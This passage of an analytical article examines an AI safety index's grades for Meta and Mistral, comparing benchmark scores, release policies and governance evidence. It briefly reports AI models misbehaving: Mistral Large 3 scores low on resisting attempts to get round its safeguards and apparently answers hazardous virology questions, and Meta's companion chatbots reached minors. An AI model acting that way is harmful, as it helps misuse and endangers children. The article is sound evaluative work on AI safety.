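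Several things changed at once in that domain. The Future of Life Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, raising the total from seven to nine. Reviewers called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a New Mexico jury's finding that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Reviewers also cited incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. Court filings unsealed in January 2026 alleged that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to such chatbots despite staff warnings. Meta called the state's account inaccurate and selective. The filings concern chatbots Meta offered its own users, so keeping Llama's weights private would not have prevented the problem.

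Meta also had no results for Muse Spark on any of the four groups of safety benchmarks, so reviewers had only five of the nine indicators. The results are probably missing because the institute collected them in May 2026, before Meta opened the model to the public through an API. Outsiders could have tested a downloadable model without waiting for Meta, so closing the flagship may have left Meta without evidence that could have helped its grade.

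The improvements in other domains had more to do with documents and testing. Reviewers noted that Meta had run more internal and external evaluations but had not tested for manipulation. They praised the "strong threat modeling" in its new safety framework but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also complained that Meta kept some thresholds secret and gave its board no power over deployment.

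Meta's Governance grade rose one step after the company gave the institute details of its whistleblowing policy. Reviewers thought the policy reasonable but objected that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Its Information Sharing grade rose two steps. Reviewers still considered Meta's disclosure record weak and its attitude to regulation adversarial, but they saw a shift in how it talked about advanced AI after a change of leadership.

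Meta probably also gained from answering the institute's survey this time, since doing so is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. If the indicators had equal shares, this one would be worth up to 4.3/60, or about 0.07 overall, nearly as much as the fine-tuning indicator. Survey answers can also raise a company's grades in other domains, as Meta's whistleblowing details did.

Keeping the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark, closed may have indirectly helped Meta's grade. In its own tests, Meta rated the model without safeguards at its "high" level for chemical and biological risk, and concluded that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. That conclusion is much easier to defend for a model on Meta's own servers than for one whose users can remove the safeguards. If Meta had published the weights, reviewers might have thought less of its Risk Assessment even after the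 same tests. Their published comments don't show how much this mattered.

### Why Mistral failed

Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- in Information Sharing. Its worst measurable weakness was on safety benchmarks, where Large 3 came last on all four overall scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mistral | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Five closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Refusal of harmful requests, and social bias | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87–0.98 |
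| AIR-Bench | Refusals across 314 categories of risk | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.77–0.93 |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, privacy, fairness and similar qualities | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | Misuse, dishonesty and overconfidence | 69.3 | 60.2 | 54.5 | 34.8–57.7 |

These tests measure how the models behave with unaltered weights, so a low score isn't a penalty for making the weights public. Z.ai's model is also downloadable, and it beat all the closed models on AIR-Bench. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.40 on that benchmark, meaning it appropriately refused about 40 per cent of the requests, roughly half the rate of the next-lowest model.

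The HELM Safety result is probably a little unfair to Mistral. One of its five tests, on social bias, gives credit only for answers that exactly match the correct one. Google's Gemini scored 0.00 on this test and Mistral's model scored 0.14, both below what guessing among the three options would produce, so the scores may reflect answer format more than bias. Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four tests, so it appears to leave out the zero, while Mistral's average includes its 0.14. Leaving out that score would raise Mistral's average from 0.67 to about 0.80, level with DeepSeek's published score.

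Mistral's other results are still poor after that correction. It scored 0.47 on HarmBench, which tests how well a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards. The next lowest score was DeepSeek's 0.68. On a set of hazardous virology questions, Mistral got the worst possible score, 100, which seems to mean that it refused none of them. But Google's and Alibaba's closed models scored 99.5 on the same questions, so keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that it will refuse them.

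Mistral offered little evidence in the other domains. The institute's evidence on Large 3 includes no tests for dangerous biological or cyber abilities and no public programme that pays people to report faults. Mistral had no safety framework, only its promises from the Seoul summit, and one reviewer dismissed such promises as "generic and used only as a reference". Some reviewers found little to assess in its governance, while others noted that no one had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there.

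Reviewers also criticized how Mistral's leaders talk about the risks of advanced AI, and considered the company the most dismissive of the nine. A company could publish weights and still take these risks seriously, so this criticism doesn't depend on Mistral's release policy.

Mistral finished 0.99 points behind Meta. Current Harms can account for at most 0.17 of that, because Meta's D- there means its average was below 1.0, and Mistral's could not be below zero. At least 0.82 of the gap therefore came from the five domains that don't contain the fine-tuning indicator. If Mistral had matched Meta's grades in those five and scored zero in Current Harms, it would have scored about 1.15 overall, a D, and finished fifth.

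Under equal shares, publishing a framework would alone have helped Mistral more than a perfect mark for fine-tuning safeguards. If reviewers had rated the framework as highly as Meta's, Mistral's overall score would have risen by between 0.17 and 0.33.

### Which model each team assessed

In the transparency index, Meta got credit for releasing weights because the FMTI team assessed one of its open models, while Mistral got none because the team assessed one of its closed models. In the safety index, the fine-tuning evidence covered a closed model from Meta and an open one from Mistral, so Meta avoided the most direct penalty for releasing weights and Mistral was exposed to it.

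This was good luck for Meta, but reversing it would not have put Mistral ahead. In the FMTI, moving the point for open weights from Meta to Mistral would leave Meta on 30 and Mistral on 19. Moving the two points for model design as well would make it 28 to 21. In the safety index, lowering Meta's score and raising Mistral's by the full 0.08 would leave Meta on 1.24 and Mistral on 0.41.

Meta's grade would, however, drop from a D+ to a D, with no change in its rank. This question may come up in the next edition, since Meta has now published the weights of a version of Muse Spark. If the institute treats the closed Muse Wonder as Meta's frontier model, it could again list Meta's frontier weights as protected.

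The choice of model affects other parts of a company's grade besides openness. In the July 2026 index, the institute's evidence on xAI covers Grok 4.1 for dangerous capabilities, Grok 4.2 for fine-tuning and Grok 4.3 for benchmarks. Its evidence on Z.ai mixes GLM-5 and GLM 5.1. A grade can therefore combine tests of an older model with the behaviour of a newer one.

### Mistral's complaint

Mistral's complaint that the safety index penalises open-source efforts is a fair criticism of the fine-tuning indicator. But if the nine indicators counted equally, Mistral would have failed even without that penalty.

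The institute emailed its survey to the companies on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. Mistral did not reply, though Z.ai, which also publishes its frontier weights, did. Mistral could have used the survey to describe any testing and whistleblowing arrangements it had and to explain how it decides which models to release.
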